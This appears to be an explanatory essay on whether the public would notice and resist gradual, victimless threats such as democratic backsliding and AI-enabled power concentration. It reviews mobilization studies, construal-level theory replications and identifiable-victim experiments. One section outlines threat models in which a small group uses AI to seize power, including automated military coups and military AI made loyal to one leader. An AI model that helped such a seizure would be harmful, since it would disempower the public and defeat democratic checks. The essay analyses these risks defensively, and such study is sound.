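# Psychological distance and abstractness as barriers to mobilizing against diffuse threats

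## The argument that people overlook threats without victims or a clear moment

A diffuse threat is one whose harm spreads over many people and a long time, with no single victim, culprit or date that marks it. Climate change is the usual example, and the slow weakening of a democracy is another. Psychologists and political scientists have offered several reasons why the public might react weakly to such threats. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now raise a related worry that AI could let a small group gain great power over everyone else without provoking much mobilization. Mobilization here means ordinary people acting together to stop something, by protest, strike, petition, organized lobbying or voting.

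Two imaginary countries lose the freedom to vote their government out. In one, soldiers close the parliament overnight. In the other, the government changes forty rules over six years. The changes include a different deadline for registering to vote, a lower retirement age for judges, and, later, a rule that lets the ruling party choose who counts the ballots. After the fortieth change, citizens still go to the polls, but the government can no longer lose. In the first country, anybody can say what happened and who did it, and a crowd can gather outside the parliament in the morning. In the second, no single day stands out as the time to protest. Each change has a dull official justification, and most hurt nobody in particular on the day they pass. A citizen who objects to the thirtieth also has to explain why the other twenty-nine went by without complaint.

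In *How Democracies Die*, the political scientists Levitsky and Ziblatt contrast Chile with Venezuela. In Chile, on September 11, 1973, jets bombed the presidential palace and democracy was gone within hours. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998, and nearly two decades passed before most observers called the country an autocracy. During that time, Chávez's government blacklisted people who had signed a petition to recall him, packed the Supreme Court, closed a major television station and abolished presidential term limits, while elections continued. When a 2011 survey asked Venezuelans to rate their country from 1 ("not at all democratic") to 10 ("completely democratic"), 51 percent gave it 8 or more. Levitsky and Ziblatt argue that when no single moment marks a regime's move into dictatorship, "nothing may set off society's alarm bells".

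The two cases are better evidence about whether people recognize a threat than about whether they resist it. Chilean president Salvador Allende spoke on national radio that morning, hoping supporters would take to the streets, but the resistance never came. Chávez met intense opposition early on, the military briefly toppled him in 2002, and the opposition won the 2015 legislative elections by a landslide. The survey figure also doesn't distinguish Venezuelans who had missed the erosion from those who had seen it and liked Chávez anyway.

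*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) explains more fully why resistance might be weak. Democratic backsliding here means the step-by-step weakening of democratic institutions by elected governments. Leaders remove checks one at a time through votes, referendums and decrees, so each step has a democratic mandate. Turkey's government passed more than five hundred laws in Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's first two years in office, and many laws passed during his years in power undercut the courts and the press. Changes to electoral districts or voter registration may seem "too arcane to be the stuff of mass mobilization", and the judges and journalists who do object are easy to dismiss as special interests. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2021) draws on sixteen cases and also finds that incremental abuses divide and disorient oppositions.

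Bermeo also offers an explanation that doesn't depend on perception. Leaders dismantle checks gradually where a majority is already forming behind them and the opposition is already weak, so some people stay silent because they agree. Bermeo adds that slow erosion leaves elections and civic groups partly intact, which gives opponents the time and means to regain power. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) followed twenty-five backsliding countries and found only one, Sri Lanka, that had sustained its recovery for more than five years. In nine, democracy was still eroding.

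### The argument applied to AI

Carried over to AI, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI could concentrate power in a few hands without visible victims or a clear moment of seizure.
2. People react weakly to threats with those features.
3. Public reaction is a check that matters: without it, a concentration of power is more likely to succeed.
4. So, if power concentrates in this way, the check would fail.

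Qureshi makes most of this argument when introducing an interview with Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. In the future Hadshar fears, law, elections and the threat of strikes formally remain but lose their effect. There is no coup or dramatic end to democracy, and people may not notice the change in time.

AI-enabled power concentration means a small group gaining far more control over others because AI does work that once needed many people's cooperation. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, concerns the extreme case, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* sets three conditions for that case: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to disempower a majority, and the result becomes so entrenched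 that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. This could happen suddenly, such as through a coup with automated military forces, or slowly, as wealth and influence pass to whoever controls the best systems while elections carry on. The slow route may not need a plotter. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in many small steps. The two routes can also mix, because a sudden seizure may depend on earlier groundwork actions, which are legal or administrative changes that make a seizure possible but are not themselves seizures. An example would be an order that military AI systems obey the president personally instead of the constitution.

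The claim that public reaction matters rests on the fact that rulers have so far needed other people's cooperation, which those people can refuse. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how small groups might seize power, points out that even dictators need soldiers to supply force and civil servants to carry out orders. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* hypothesises that ordinary citizens have had unusual leverage since industrialisation, because it gathered workers in cities and important firms while states came to depend on mass taxation and on citizens' willingness to make sacrifices in war.

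The argument could hold or fail regardless of whether the psychology is right. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar suspects that narrower groups, such as journalists and the Supreme Court, are more important checks than the public as a whole. Some of these people read rule changes as part of their job, so they may notice a threat that most voters miss.

The argument is also weak because it assumes the public would have leverage. 80,000 Hours argues that strikes and uprisings lose their force once machines do the work and the fighting. An alert and furious public would then fail just as an inattentive one would. Hadshar also worries that change could come too fast for institutions to respond, which is close to the opposite of gradual change. So if the public check failed, that would not show that people had overlooked anything. The premises do interact in a way that makes the worry worse,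 though, because public reaction counts most while people still have labour to withhold (Hadshar thinks manual workers might even gain bargaining power for a time), and a drift would be hardest to see during those years.

### Four steps from a change to a protest

"People react weakly" can describe several different failures, because mobilization takes four steps: noticing a change, judging it a threat, caring enough to act, and acting together. The voter in the country of forty rules may never hear that the registration deadline has moved, or she may hear of it and assume the change is routine. She may recognize the threat but put her sick child and her job first. Or she may be willing to march but expect that no one will join her.

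Even for threats that are easy to see, most people drop out somewhere along this path. *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how individuals join movements, reports a 1987 study by Klandermans and Oegema of the Dutch campaign against cruise missiles. Of the people they sampled, 74 percent opposed the missiles and 4 percent went to the large demonstration. To attend, an opponent had to have contact with the movement, believe the march would have some effect, know others who were going, and not be prevented by obstacles such as illness or work. A later study by the same researchers followed a petition against the missiles, which took a minute to sign. Of those who intended to sign, 18.2 percent changed their minds within months and 14.8 percent of the remainder never signed, so about 70 percent did.

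The chapter's most useful case is Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant whose accident in March 1979 led more than 150,000 residents to evacuate. This threat had a date, a culprit and a nearby location. Residents formed a group to stop the plant from restarting, and 13 percent of the locals who agreed with its aims took part. Among the other 87 percent, the most common reason for not taking part was not knowing that the group existed (26 percent), followed by family and personal preoccupations (18 percent). Only 4 percent denied that the problem was serious. The figures cover only people who already shared the group's aims, so they don't measure how many others dropped out earlier, at the stage of noticing or judging the threat. But if only 13 percent of sympathizers take part after a nearby reactor accident, low turnout against a diffuse threat is weak evidence that its diffuseness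 kept people from taking part.

Klandermans (2015) writes in *Collective Action* that even mass mobilization rarely involves more than a few percent of a population, and explains turnout, the last step, partly as a self-fulfilling prophecy: people who expect few others to come stay home, so few come. They lack collective efficacy, the belief that acting together can change the outcome. Across 182 earlier studies, van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears found in *Toward an integrative social identity model of collective action* that taking action was associated with three things: collective efficacy, a sense that one's group suffers an injustice, and strong identification with that group. A diffuse threat provides little basis for the last two. The forty rules wrong every voter only slightly, and not many people think of "every voter" as a group they belong to.

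### Four properties of diffuse threats

Discussions of diffuse threats often conflate four properties. Psychological distance is how far away a threat seems in time, space, social terms or likelihood. Abstractness concerns how a person pictures the threat, and psychologists call the degree of abstraction the construal level. For example, "the erosion of judicial independence" is more abstract than a judge clearing her desk. A threat may also lack an identified victim, so that nobody can point to a particular person it has hurt. Finally, it may be gradual, with each step too small to alarm anyone.

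Distance, abstractness, gradual onset and a lack of identifiable victims do not always occur together. An asteroid due in 2090 is distant, but it is easy to picture and would strike suddenly. Lead in a town's water pipes is close and does its harm gradually, but its victims can be named once doctors test the children. The forty rule changes are abstract and gradual and have few victims, but they are hardly distant, since they are happening now in the citizen's own country. Distance alone would therefore explain little of the public's silence about them.

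These properties could block different steps in responding to a threat. Gradualness is a likely reason people fail to notice one, because each new rule differs so little from the last. Abstractness makes a threat harder to judge, so a voter who cannot picture what a packed election commission does will struggle to see it as a danger. Distance and the lack of a victim have more to do with whether people care. Construal-level theory, which *Psychological Distance and Mental Abstraction* re-examines, ties distance to abstract thinking. The identifiable-victim effect is the reported tendency to help one specific person more than unidentified or statistical victims.

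Gradual change may also make it harder for people to act together. A crowd needs a day on which to gather, and a trigger event provides one. This is a single public occurrence that people can point to as the moment a threat became real. Klandermans gives the example of a plan for a waste incinerator next to a neighbourhood, whose announcement can turn residents into a group almost at once. Bermeo observes that slow slides toward authoritarianism often lack that "bright spark". If so, these problems need different remedies. The story of one ruined journalist might make people care, but it would not give them a date to gather, and it would not help a voter who has never heard of the rules.

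### How to read the size of an effect

Much of the evidence on these steps comes from experiments, and reading it requires some statistical terms. Suppose researchers ask 200 people to read about the soldiers and another 200 to read about the forty rules, then ask everyone to rate their willingness to protest from 0 to 10. The soldiers average 6 and the rules average 5. Whether one point is a lot depends on how much people's ratings vary within each group. The standard deviation measures the typical spread around the average, and Cohen's d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 2 points, d is 1 divided by 2, or 0.5. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even at 0.5 the two groups overlap heavily. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who read about the soldiers would be more willing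 to protest only about 64 percent of the time.

Repeating the study with another 400 people would give a slightly different estimate. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the ranges would contain the true value. With 200 people in each group, the interval around 0.5 runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. With only 20 in each group, it runs from about −0.1 to 1.1, so the forty rules could make no difference or even provoke more protest.

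Small studies are more misleading when journals prefer striking results. With 20 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations before its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. If the true effect is 0.2 and journals print only positive results that meet this threshold, every published study will overstate the effect at least threefold. Registered reports guard against this because reviewers judge a study's plan, and the journal accepts it, before anyone collects data. The result is then published whichever way it comes out, and the researchers cannot quietly switch to an analysis that gives a larger number.

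## Distance and abstract thinking in the laboratory

Construal-level theory describes how people think about things they can't experience directly, and how that thinking changes as those things get further away. The psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope published the first experiments on it in 1998, and hundreds have followed. The theory starts from the observation that people perceive only what is happening to them here and now. They have to imagine everything else, such as next year's election or a stranger's arrest.

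The theory covers all four kinds of psychological distance. For the voter in the country of forty rules, a law that takes effect in ten years is distant in time, and a law in another country is distant in space. A law that harms a minority she has never met is socially distant, and one that parliament will probably reject is distant in likelihood. Trope and Liberman expect all four distances to have similar effects because people measure each one from the same starting point, their own actual situation here and now.

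Distance is expected to make people picture things more abstractly. *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) illustrates abstraction with a piece of pie. Someone who pictures it concretely thinks of a homemade blueberry pie with a lattice crust, while someone who pictures it abstractly thinks of a dessert. The abstract picture keeps the central features and drops the details. Distance should favour it because details often don't carry over to other times and places. A request to "play a CD" makes sense only where people own CDs, but a request to "play some music" works almost anywhere, in almost any decade. Likewise, the voter can't know which form a law ten years away would require her to fill in, but she can be fairly sure that the law will affect who gets to vote.

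Trope and Liberman also claim that the more abstract picture changes people's choices. How good an outcome would be is part of the abstract picture, and how easy it would be to get is part of the concrete one, so distance should make people care more about how good the outcome is and less about how easy it is to get. Todorov, Goren and Trope tested this in 2007 by asking people how willing they were to sign up for promotional campaigns, some especially attractive and others especially easy to take part in. When a campaign was unlikely to happen, people were more willing to sign up for the attractive ones and less willing to sign up for the easy ones.

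According to the theory, then, distance makes thinking more abstract, and abstract thinking changes decisions. If distance does not make thinking more abstract, it may still affect decisions, but the theory does not explain how.

To test the first link, researchers need a measure of how abstractly someone is thinking. The most widely used is the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire Vallacher and Wegner published in 1989. It lists 25 everyday actions and offers two descriptions of each, one about how a person does it and one about why. *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, by Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, lists all the items. "Locking a door", for example, is either "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". One item, "voting", is political, and its descriptions are "marking a ballot" and "influencing the election". A person's score is the number of "why" descriptions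 they choose. In a typical experiment, half the participants imagine doing these things tomorrow and half imagine doing them next year. The theory predicts a higher average score in the second group.

### Why the theory does not predict less concern

Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016), in *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*, point out that in theory distance should change what people base a decision on, but not necessarily how willing they are to act. It therefore doesn't follow from the theory that people who picture a threat abstractly will care less about it. People should rely more on general values when something is far away, because those values belong to the abstract picture, and more on practical obstacles and other people's opinions when it is close. Two earlier experiments fit this account. Ledgerwood, Trope and Chaiken found that people in a distant frame of mind judged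 a policy by their own broad values, while people in a near one relied more on incidental information such as what others thought. Eyal and colleagues found that values better predicted what people intended to do in the distant future, while feasibility better predicted what they intended to do soon.

The theory implies that a distant loss of freedom could provoke stronger objections than an imminent one. Suppose a voter values fair elections, and the government announces that in ten years the ruling party will choose who counts the ballots. The theory predicts that she will see an attack on fair elections and object. If the change comes next month, it predicts that she will think more about whether a protest is worth a day's pay and what her neighbours would say. Distance should have the opposite effect on a voter who values a strong leader above fair elections. Eyal, Liberman and Trope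 reported that people judged moral offences more harshly when they imagined them further in the future, but Gong and Medin found the reverse when they repeated the work, and Žeželj and Jokić found no reliable difference.

Brügger and colleagues tested the idea on climate change. Campaigners had hoped that describing local effects, or "proximising" the problem, would make people more willing to act. In the first experiment, 80 psychology students at a British university read about the causes and consequences of climate change. One version mentioned the UK three times, and the other referred to the whole world in the same places. The researchers treated fear as a concrete, immediate reaction and scepticism about climate change as an abstract belief, so they predicted that fear would guide students who had read about the UK and scepticism would guide those who had read about the world.

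The two texts produced almost the same average support for policies to cut emissions, 3.58 and 3.54 on a five-point scale. But the two groups' judgements of risk depended on different things. Among students who had read about the UK, the more frightened thought harmful effects were more likely, and scepticism made no clear difference. Among those who had read about the world, fear made no clear difference, but students who were one standard deviation more sceptical rated the risks 0.58 standard deviations lower.

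The evidence for this switch is inconsistent. It appeared in four of the ten combinations that Brügger and colleagues tested, but in none that concerned what students planned to do themselves. Sceptics were less willing to act whichever text they had read. In one of the four, students who had read about the world supported climate policy less if they were more fearful, which the researchers had not predicted. The researchers also asked students to sort thirty effects of climate change into groups, expecting abstract thinkers to use fewer, broader groups. Both sets of students used about the same number, so there was no sign that the texts had changed how abstractly they thought. With only about 40 students per text, a moderate effect of distance in either direction is still possible despite the nearly equal averages.

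In a second experiment, Brügger and colleagues tried to show that fear was the cause. They varied the distance of the text and also showed participants one of two videos, each about three minutes long. One had dramatic music, howling wind and cow carcasses on parched ground. The other covered the same consequences with neutral music and live sheep on land without grass. The first video frightened people more in a pilot test, but in the main experiment the choice of video did not change the effect of distance. The earlier pattern returned only when the researchers analyzed the results by how much fear participants reported, whichever video they had watched. People who report more fear may differ from others in many ways, so the pattern could have another cause.

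### How strong the evidence looked before 2026

In Liberman and Trope's first test of the link between distance and abstraction, 32 participants chose descriptions for 19 of the 25 actions. Those who imagined acting next year chose more abstract descriptions than those who imagined acting tomorrow. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) calculate the difference as a Cohen's d of 0.92 (confidence interval 0.18 to 1.66). In 2006, Fujita and colleagues asked 68 students in New York to imagine moving to an apartment either 3 miles away or 3,000 miles away, outside Los Angeles. The students who imagined the distant apartment described activities there more abstractly, with a d of 0.55. Both samples were small, and a study the size of Liberman and Trope's could detect only a large effect.

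Other researchers found support with quite different methods. In another study by Fujita and colleagues, New York University students watched a video and described it in writing. They used more abstract language if they believed it had been filmed at the university's campus in Florence rather than the one in Manhattan. Wakslak and colleagues told people they had either a 95 percent or a 5 percent chance of later taking a test in which they would identify objects from fragments of pictures. Those with the lower chance did better on the practice items, where it helps to see the whole rather than the parts.

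In 2015, Soderberg and colleagues combined 125 studies of the effect of distance on abstraction and found a medium average effect of 0.475. Labs with no ties to Trope and Liberman found effects as large as those found by the pair's current and former lab members. Soderberg and colleagues calculated that it would take 15,202 missing studies with an average effect of zero to make the result statistically non-significant.

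Soderberg and colleagues did find signs that some weak results were missing. If journals published everything, the small studies in a collection would scatter evenly on both sides of the average. A technique called trim-and-fill corrects for a gap on one side by adding imaginary studies until the scatter is even. Here it added 39, and the average fell to 0.299. Soderberg and colleagues still preferred the unadjusted average, reasoning that imprecise questionnaires make effects look smaller than they are, which would partly offset the missing studies. They acknowledged that nobody could tell which bias was larger.

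In 2024, Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the data of Soderberg and colleagues and, as Calderon and colleagues report, got a lower estimate for the effect of distance on abstraction, close to zero. They also found far more positive results than studies with so little statistical power should have produced. They used robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* applies to the field more widely. This method averages across many statistical models, some with a real effect and some without, and gives more weight to those that fit the data better, so it doesn't depend on a single guess about how publication has distorted the evidence.

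An estimate near zero from this method doesn't prove that the effect is absent. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on a website about the reliability of psychological research, argues that the method pulls results toward zero twice, first through its starting assumptions about how large effects are likely to be, and then by averaging in models where the effect is exactly zero.

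The same website had already criticized this research using another method. Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) collected 3,970 test results from 200 articles and used their strength to estimate that only 14 percent of researchers' tests, including unpublished ones, produced significant results. At that rate, up to 31 percent of the published significant findings could be false positives, or as many as 67 percent given the margin of error. The 14 percent estimate is lower than the one for candidate-gene studies, a discredited line of genetics research.

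### The 2026 replication

In a registered report, Calderon and colleagues retested the link between distance and abstraction on a much larger scale. Seventy-eight labs in 27 countries and regions collected usable data from 11,775 people, whose median age was 20 and 69 percent of whom were women. The organizers first tested five measures of abstraction by telling people to think more concretely or more abstractly. Only scores on the Behavior Identification Form changed as expected, and the effect was large (d = 1.42). The organizers then randomly assigned each participant to one of four experiments, one for each kind of distance.

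The experiment on time repeated Liberman and Trope's, and the one on space repeated Fujita and colleagues', with locations chosen to suit each lab. In Gothenburg, the new home was either less than 5 kilometres away or outside Kiruna, more than 1,200 kilometres north. The organizers found no suitable studies of social distance or likelihood to repeat, so they adapted the same designs. In the social experiment, a 24-year-old British woman might imagine the actions of Hannah, who is 26 and shares her interests, or of Paul, who is 44 and has little in common with her. In the likelihood experiment, participants imagined helping a friend with a house move that had either a 95 percent or a 5 percent chance of happening.

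| Distance | Near and distant versions | d in the original | d in 2026 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | A home near one's own city or near a remote one | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social | A similar or a dissimilar person | No original | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | A 95% or a 5% chance | No original | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

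Only the effect of time went in the predicted direction with an interval that excluded zero, and it was less than a tenth the size of the original effect. Participants who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for those who imagined tomorrow. A new experiment would need 4,927 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small, while the median earlier experiment on distance and abstraction had 70. The effect also varied by action. Of the 19 items, five moved reliably in the predicted direction and five in the opposite direction.

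In the social experiment, people described the dissimilar person's actions more concretely, the opposite of the predicted effect, because of a flaw in the questionnaire. Its abstract descriptions tend to sound more flattering than its concrete ones (for greeting someone, "showing friendliness" sounds warmer than "saying hello"), and people who compared the pairs rated the abstract options 0.75 standard deviations more positive. Participants in the social experiment gave the more flattering descriptions, usually the abstract ones, to the person who resembled them. After Calderon and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect of social distance was almost zero, at 0.006. The same adjustment raised the effect of time slightly, to 0.12, and left the other two near zero.

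A separate project had already tested a broader sample of the theory's findings. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at the Budapest meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS), repeated 20 published studies with 6,513 participants in total, two and a half times as many as the originals. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average effect was a correlation below 0.10, equivalent to a d below about 0.2.

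The auditors drew their studies at random, so they did not single out weak ones. A replication can still fail when a small effect is real. With about 326 people per study, a simple two-group comparison would detect a true d of 0.2 less than half the time. But if all 20 effects had been real and of that size, about nine of the replications should have succeeded, and only one did.

### The defence of the theory

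The journal *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science* published both Calderon and colleagues' report and a reply defending the theory, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, which argues that the project fell short of the usual standards of psychological research. According to this commentary, many participants weren't paying attention, some weren't native speakers of the language they answered in, and some translations changed the meaning of the materials. It also describes the manipulations of distance as confusing, weak or confounded with how positive the descriptions sounded.

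Inattention was a problem in the experiment on time, where 21.5 percent of participants couldn't correctly say when they had been asked to imagine the activities taking place. When Calderon and colleagues removed them, the estimated effect stayed at 0.08, although its interval now just included zero. One question won't identify every inattentive participant. But even if half of all participants had ignored the instructions and shown no effect, an overall effect of 0.08 would imply only about 0.16 among the rest, far below the original 0.92.

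The complaint about bad translations is harder for outsiders to settle. Bad translations should have produced weaker effects in some languages than in others, but Calderon and colleagues found no evidence that results varied by language or country. They also checked each translation by having it independently translated back. Particular items may still contain mistakes, but these would not explain why the effects were so small across the whole project.

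The objection to the manipulations is stronger. Calderon and colleagues checked that their versions felt near or distant, and found large differences (d between 0.98 and 1.98). But they asked people who had taken part in one of the other three experiments. The answers confirm that next year feels further away than tomorrow, but not that someone choosing between "applying brush strokes" and "making the room look fresh" still had next year in mind. The defenders complain that the checks did not test the actual manipulations.

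An earlier experiment suggests that this could matter. Sánchez and colleagues made participants work harder at imagining the future. The students picked the correct date, either one day or one year ahead, and then spent a full minute imagining their lives on that date. The researchers had decided in advance to exclude anyone who got the date wrong or later misremembered it. After all exclusions, 485 people remained. Those who imagined next year chose 13.88 abstract descriptions out of 25 on average, compared with 12.60 for those who imagined tomorrow (d = 0.276).

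This is good evidence for a small effect of time under favourable conditions. In their commentary, the defenders reanalyse some of the data from Calderon and colleagues and report a new replication, and both show an effect of time on abstraction. But an unpublished 2009 experiment by Bar-Anan, which Sánchez and colleagues list among earlier tests, found an effect of 0.18 in the opposite direction to the one predicted. It had 897 participants, more than any other study except the 2026 project. The larger studies are compatible with a weak effect of time that depends on how vividly people imagine the future, but they give little reason to expect the large effects that made the theory famous. The defenders' new results concern only time, so the evidence for the other three distances is even weaker.

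The second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises questions about design and measurement, but it focuses on how psychologists should respond when a well-known theory does badly. It proposes that researchers organize the evidence for construal-level theory so that others can find it, reuse it and revise the theory as results accumulate, and it rejects a simple verdict of success or failure.

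That would help only if the theory's supporters also specify when distance should matter and by how much. If the effect appears only after a minute of guided imagination, it's unlikely to play a large part in how people react to a headline about election law. Calderon and colleagues similarly argue that a theory this broad should be able to identify the conditions under which its effects reliably appear. They do not appear to have published an answer to either commentary yet.

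They also concede that their measure limits their conclusions. The Behavior Identification Form measures whether people think about why or how they do something, but Trope and Liberman also count thinking in broad categories, or about causes instead of effects, as abstract. A better measure might reveal a stronger link with distance. But the choice of measure is less likely to explain the weak evidence for the theory as a whole, because the audit sampled the wider literature and also found very small effects.

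None of these experiments measured political action. Participants in the 2026 project described painting rooms and brushing teeth, and nobody asked them to judge a threat, sign a petition or join a march. People might neglect a loss of freedom expected in 2060 for reasons that don't depend on abstract thinking, such as assuming they will be dead by then or trusting somebody else to stop it first.

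The item on voting is the closest the questionnaire comes to politics. Liberman and Trope dropped it because it didn't suit their sample, but Sánchez and colleagues kept it. They found that 51 percent of the students who imagined the next day described voting as "influencing the election", compared with 50 percent of those who imagined the next year. Each figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

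## Identified and statistical victims in experiments on helping

Even if distance has little effect on how abstractly people think, a diffuse threat could leave them unmoved because nobody can name a person it has hurt. The best-known example of a named victim drawing help is Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell down a well in Texas in 1987. The public sent her family more than $700,000. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, point out that the same money spent on preventive health care might have saved hundreds of children. They trace the idea to Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1968 that a particular person's death stirs guilt and awe, most of which disappear when the death is statistical. A statistical victim is known only as part of a number, such as one of the children who will die on the roads next year.

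Researchers have often conflated three claims under the name "identifiable-victim effect". Identifiability is the claim that people help a particular person more than an unspecified one. Singularity is the claim that they help one person more than a group with the same need. Compassion fade is the claim that sympathy and help keep shrinking as the number of victims grows. Suppose a new registration deadline prevents 90,000 people from voting. Identifiability implies that readers will care more about a named and photographed nurse whom officials turned away than about an unnamed voter. Singularity implies that they will care more if a newspaper profiles the nurse alone than if it profiles her alongside seven others. Compassion fade implies that they would have cared more if the deadline had kept only 900 people from voting.

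### Why one person might matter more than a number

The usual explanation is that people respond to others' suffering through both quick feeling and slower calculation. A specific person evokes feeling, while a statistic has to be grasped through calculation, which motivates people less. The psychologist Paul Slovic calls this failure of large numbers to move people "psychic numbing." In his account, feeling is strongest for a single victim, weaker for two, and collapses when the victims become a statistic. Slovic (2007), in *If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act*, concludes that moral feeling can't be trusted to produce a response to genocide, so law and institutions have to compel one. That remedy is less reliable when the threat is to the institutions themselves, as when a government packs the courts that were supposed to act if the public did not.

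A rival explanation, which has less to do with emotion, is that people judge harm by the proportion of a group affected. Ten deaths seem catastrophic in a village of 200 but minor in a country of millions. A single identified victim is a group of one, so rescuing her solves the whole problem. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, examined this and three other possible causes: identified victims are more vivid, their suffering is certain, and it has usually already happened, which makes blame easier to assign. According to Small and Loewenstein, only the proportion explanation received strong support.

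Both explanations predict a weak response to the forty rules, but they imply different remedies. Campaigners should tell the nurse's story if feeling matters more, but if proportion does, they might do better to ask supporters to help restore every lost registration in one small town, where they could see a whole problem solved.

### The original experiments

Donors who are told a victim's name or age may be responding to those details rather than to the fact that the victim is identified. To test identifiability alone, Small and Loewenstein told donors nothing about the victim and varied only whether somebody had already been picked. Students at Carnegie Mellon University each received $10 in tokens and a number, then drew cards that determined who kept the money. Each student who kept it could share it with one who had lost it. Some drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give,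 and others knew they would draw it immediately afterwards, but none of them ever learned whose number it was.

Students gave an average of $3.42 when they had already drawn the number and $2.12 when they had not (d of about 0.6). In the first group, 46 percent gave at least half their money, compared with 19 percent in the second. That is a large difference for such a slight change, but the researchers assigned whole sessions of about ten students to the same condition. With 76 givers in total, one or two unusually generous sessions could account for much of the difference.

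Small and Loewenstein then paid 234 people at the airport and shopping centres around Pittsburgh $5 each to complete an unrelated survey, and handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes for poor families. The letter described four families and said either that the charity had already chosen one for its next house or that it would choose one later. People gave $2.93 on average to a family already chosen and $2.33 to one not yet chosen (d about 0.26), a difference that was barely statistically significant. When the researchers showed the letters to 42 students, those who read about a chosen family did not report feeling clearly more sympathy or responsibility. The experiments therefore gave no direct evidence that feelings caused the difference in donations.

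Later experiments described the victims more fully. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each and invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some saw a photograph and short description of a little girl, and others read statistics about hunger affecting millions of Africans. Half of each group first read a brief lesson on how people typically react more strongly to specific people than to statistics, with Jessica McClure as the example.

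Without the lesson, people gave the girl $2.83 and the statistical victims $1.17. With it, they gave the girl $1.36 and the statistical victims $1.26. The lesson made people more consistent, but only by making them less generous to the girl. A second study of 99 people tested whether the lesson's wording had implied that donors give too much to individuals. Changing the wording from people giving "more" to identified victims to people giving "less" to statistical ones made no difference.

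Small and colleagues found the same pattern without a lesson. When they printed the hunger statistics beside the girl's story, average donations fell from $2.38 to $1.43. In another study, people gave her $1.19 if they had just done arithmetic and $2.34 if they had answered questions about their feelings. Neither exercise reliably changed donations to the statistical victims. However, one of the questions about feelings was about the word "baby", which may have made people think of children as well as putting them in an emotional frame of mind. The article also gives the same test value but different significance levels for two comparisons, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

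The evidence that feelings explain the results is weaker than one might assume from the donations. In the study with the lesson, people who saw the girl did not report clearly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. Feelings and donations were more strongly correlated among those who saw the girl and had no lesson (.55, compared with .33 to .39 in the other groups), but each group had only about 30 people, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

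Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, varied both the number of victims and how much people knew about them. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University that a new drug could save either one sick child or eight. The drug would cost 1.5 million shekels, about $300,000, in both cases. Some students learned nothing else about the children, and others learned their ages, their ages and names, or their ages and names with photographs. The researchers cut the individual photographs from the group portrait, so the same eight children appeared in both versions.

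| What students learned | Average offer for one child (shekels) | Average offer for eight children (shekels) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and photograph | 84 | 43 |

Identifying the victims raised offers for a single child but made almost no difference for a group of eight. Even for one child, only the version with a photograph differed reliably from the version with no details. These offers were hypothetical, but Kogut and Ritov repeated part of the study with real money. They paid 78 students ten shekels each and gave them the chance to donate. Students gave an average of 6.37 shekels for one photographed child and 3.22 for the group of eight, an effect size (d) of about 0.7.

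The students also reported more distress about the single child (5.66 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.92 for the group), which fits the emotional explanation, but they did not report more sympathy. Kogut and Ritov suspected that social norms affect answers about sympathy more than answers about distress, since few people want to admit feeling little compassion for a sick child. They also warned that their victims were attractive young children from the donors' own society. In *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, Kogut, Slovic and Vastfjall (2015) later found a preference for single victims among western Israelis but not among Bedouin participants, whose culture is more collectivist.

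*Helping one or helping many?* combined 41 studies of compassion fade, with 13,259 participants, and found that people tended to help less when the group of victims was larger. Here too, journals' preference for striking results may have inflated the average effect.

### Larger tests of the effect

Estimates of how much identifying a victim increases helping vary widely. When planning the study reported in *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023) calculated an average effect of d = 0.55 from earlier experiments that gave a child's name, age and photograph. A broader meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016) had found a much smaller effect. Across 41 comparisons, the correlation between identifying victims and helping them was .05 (interval .003 to .10), equivalent to a d of about 0.1. The correlation was .10 when the identified victim was a single person and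 −.09 when researchers identified a group, so identifying a group may have slightly reduced help.

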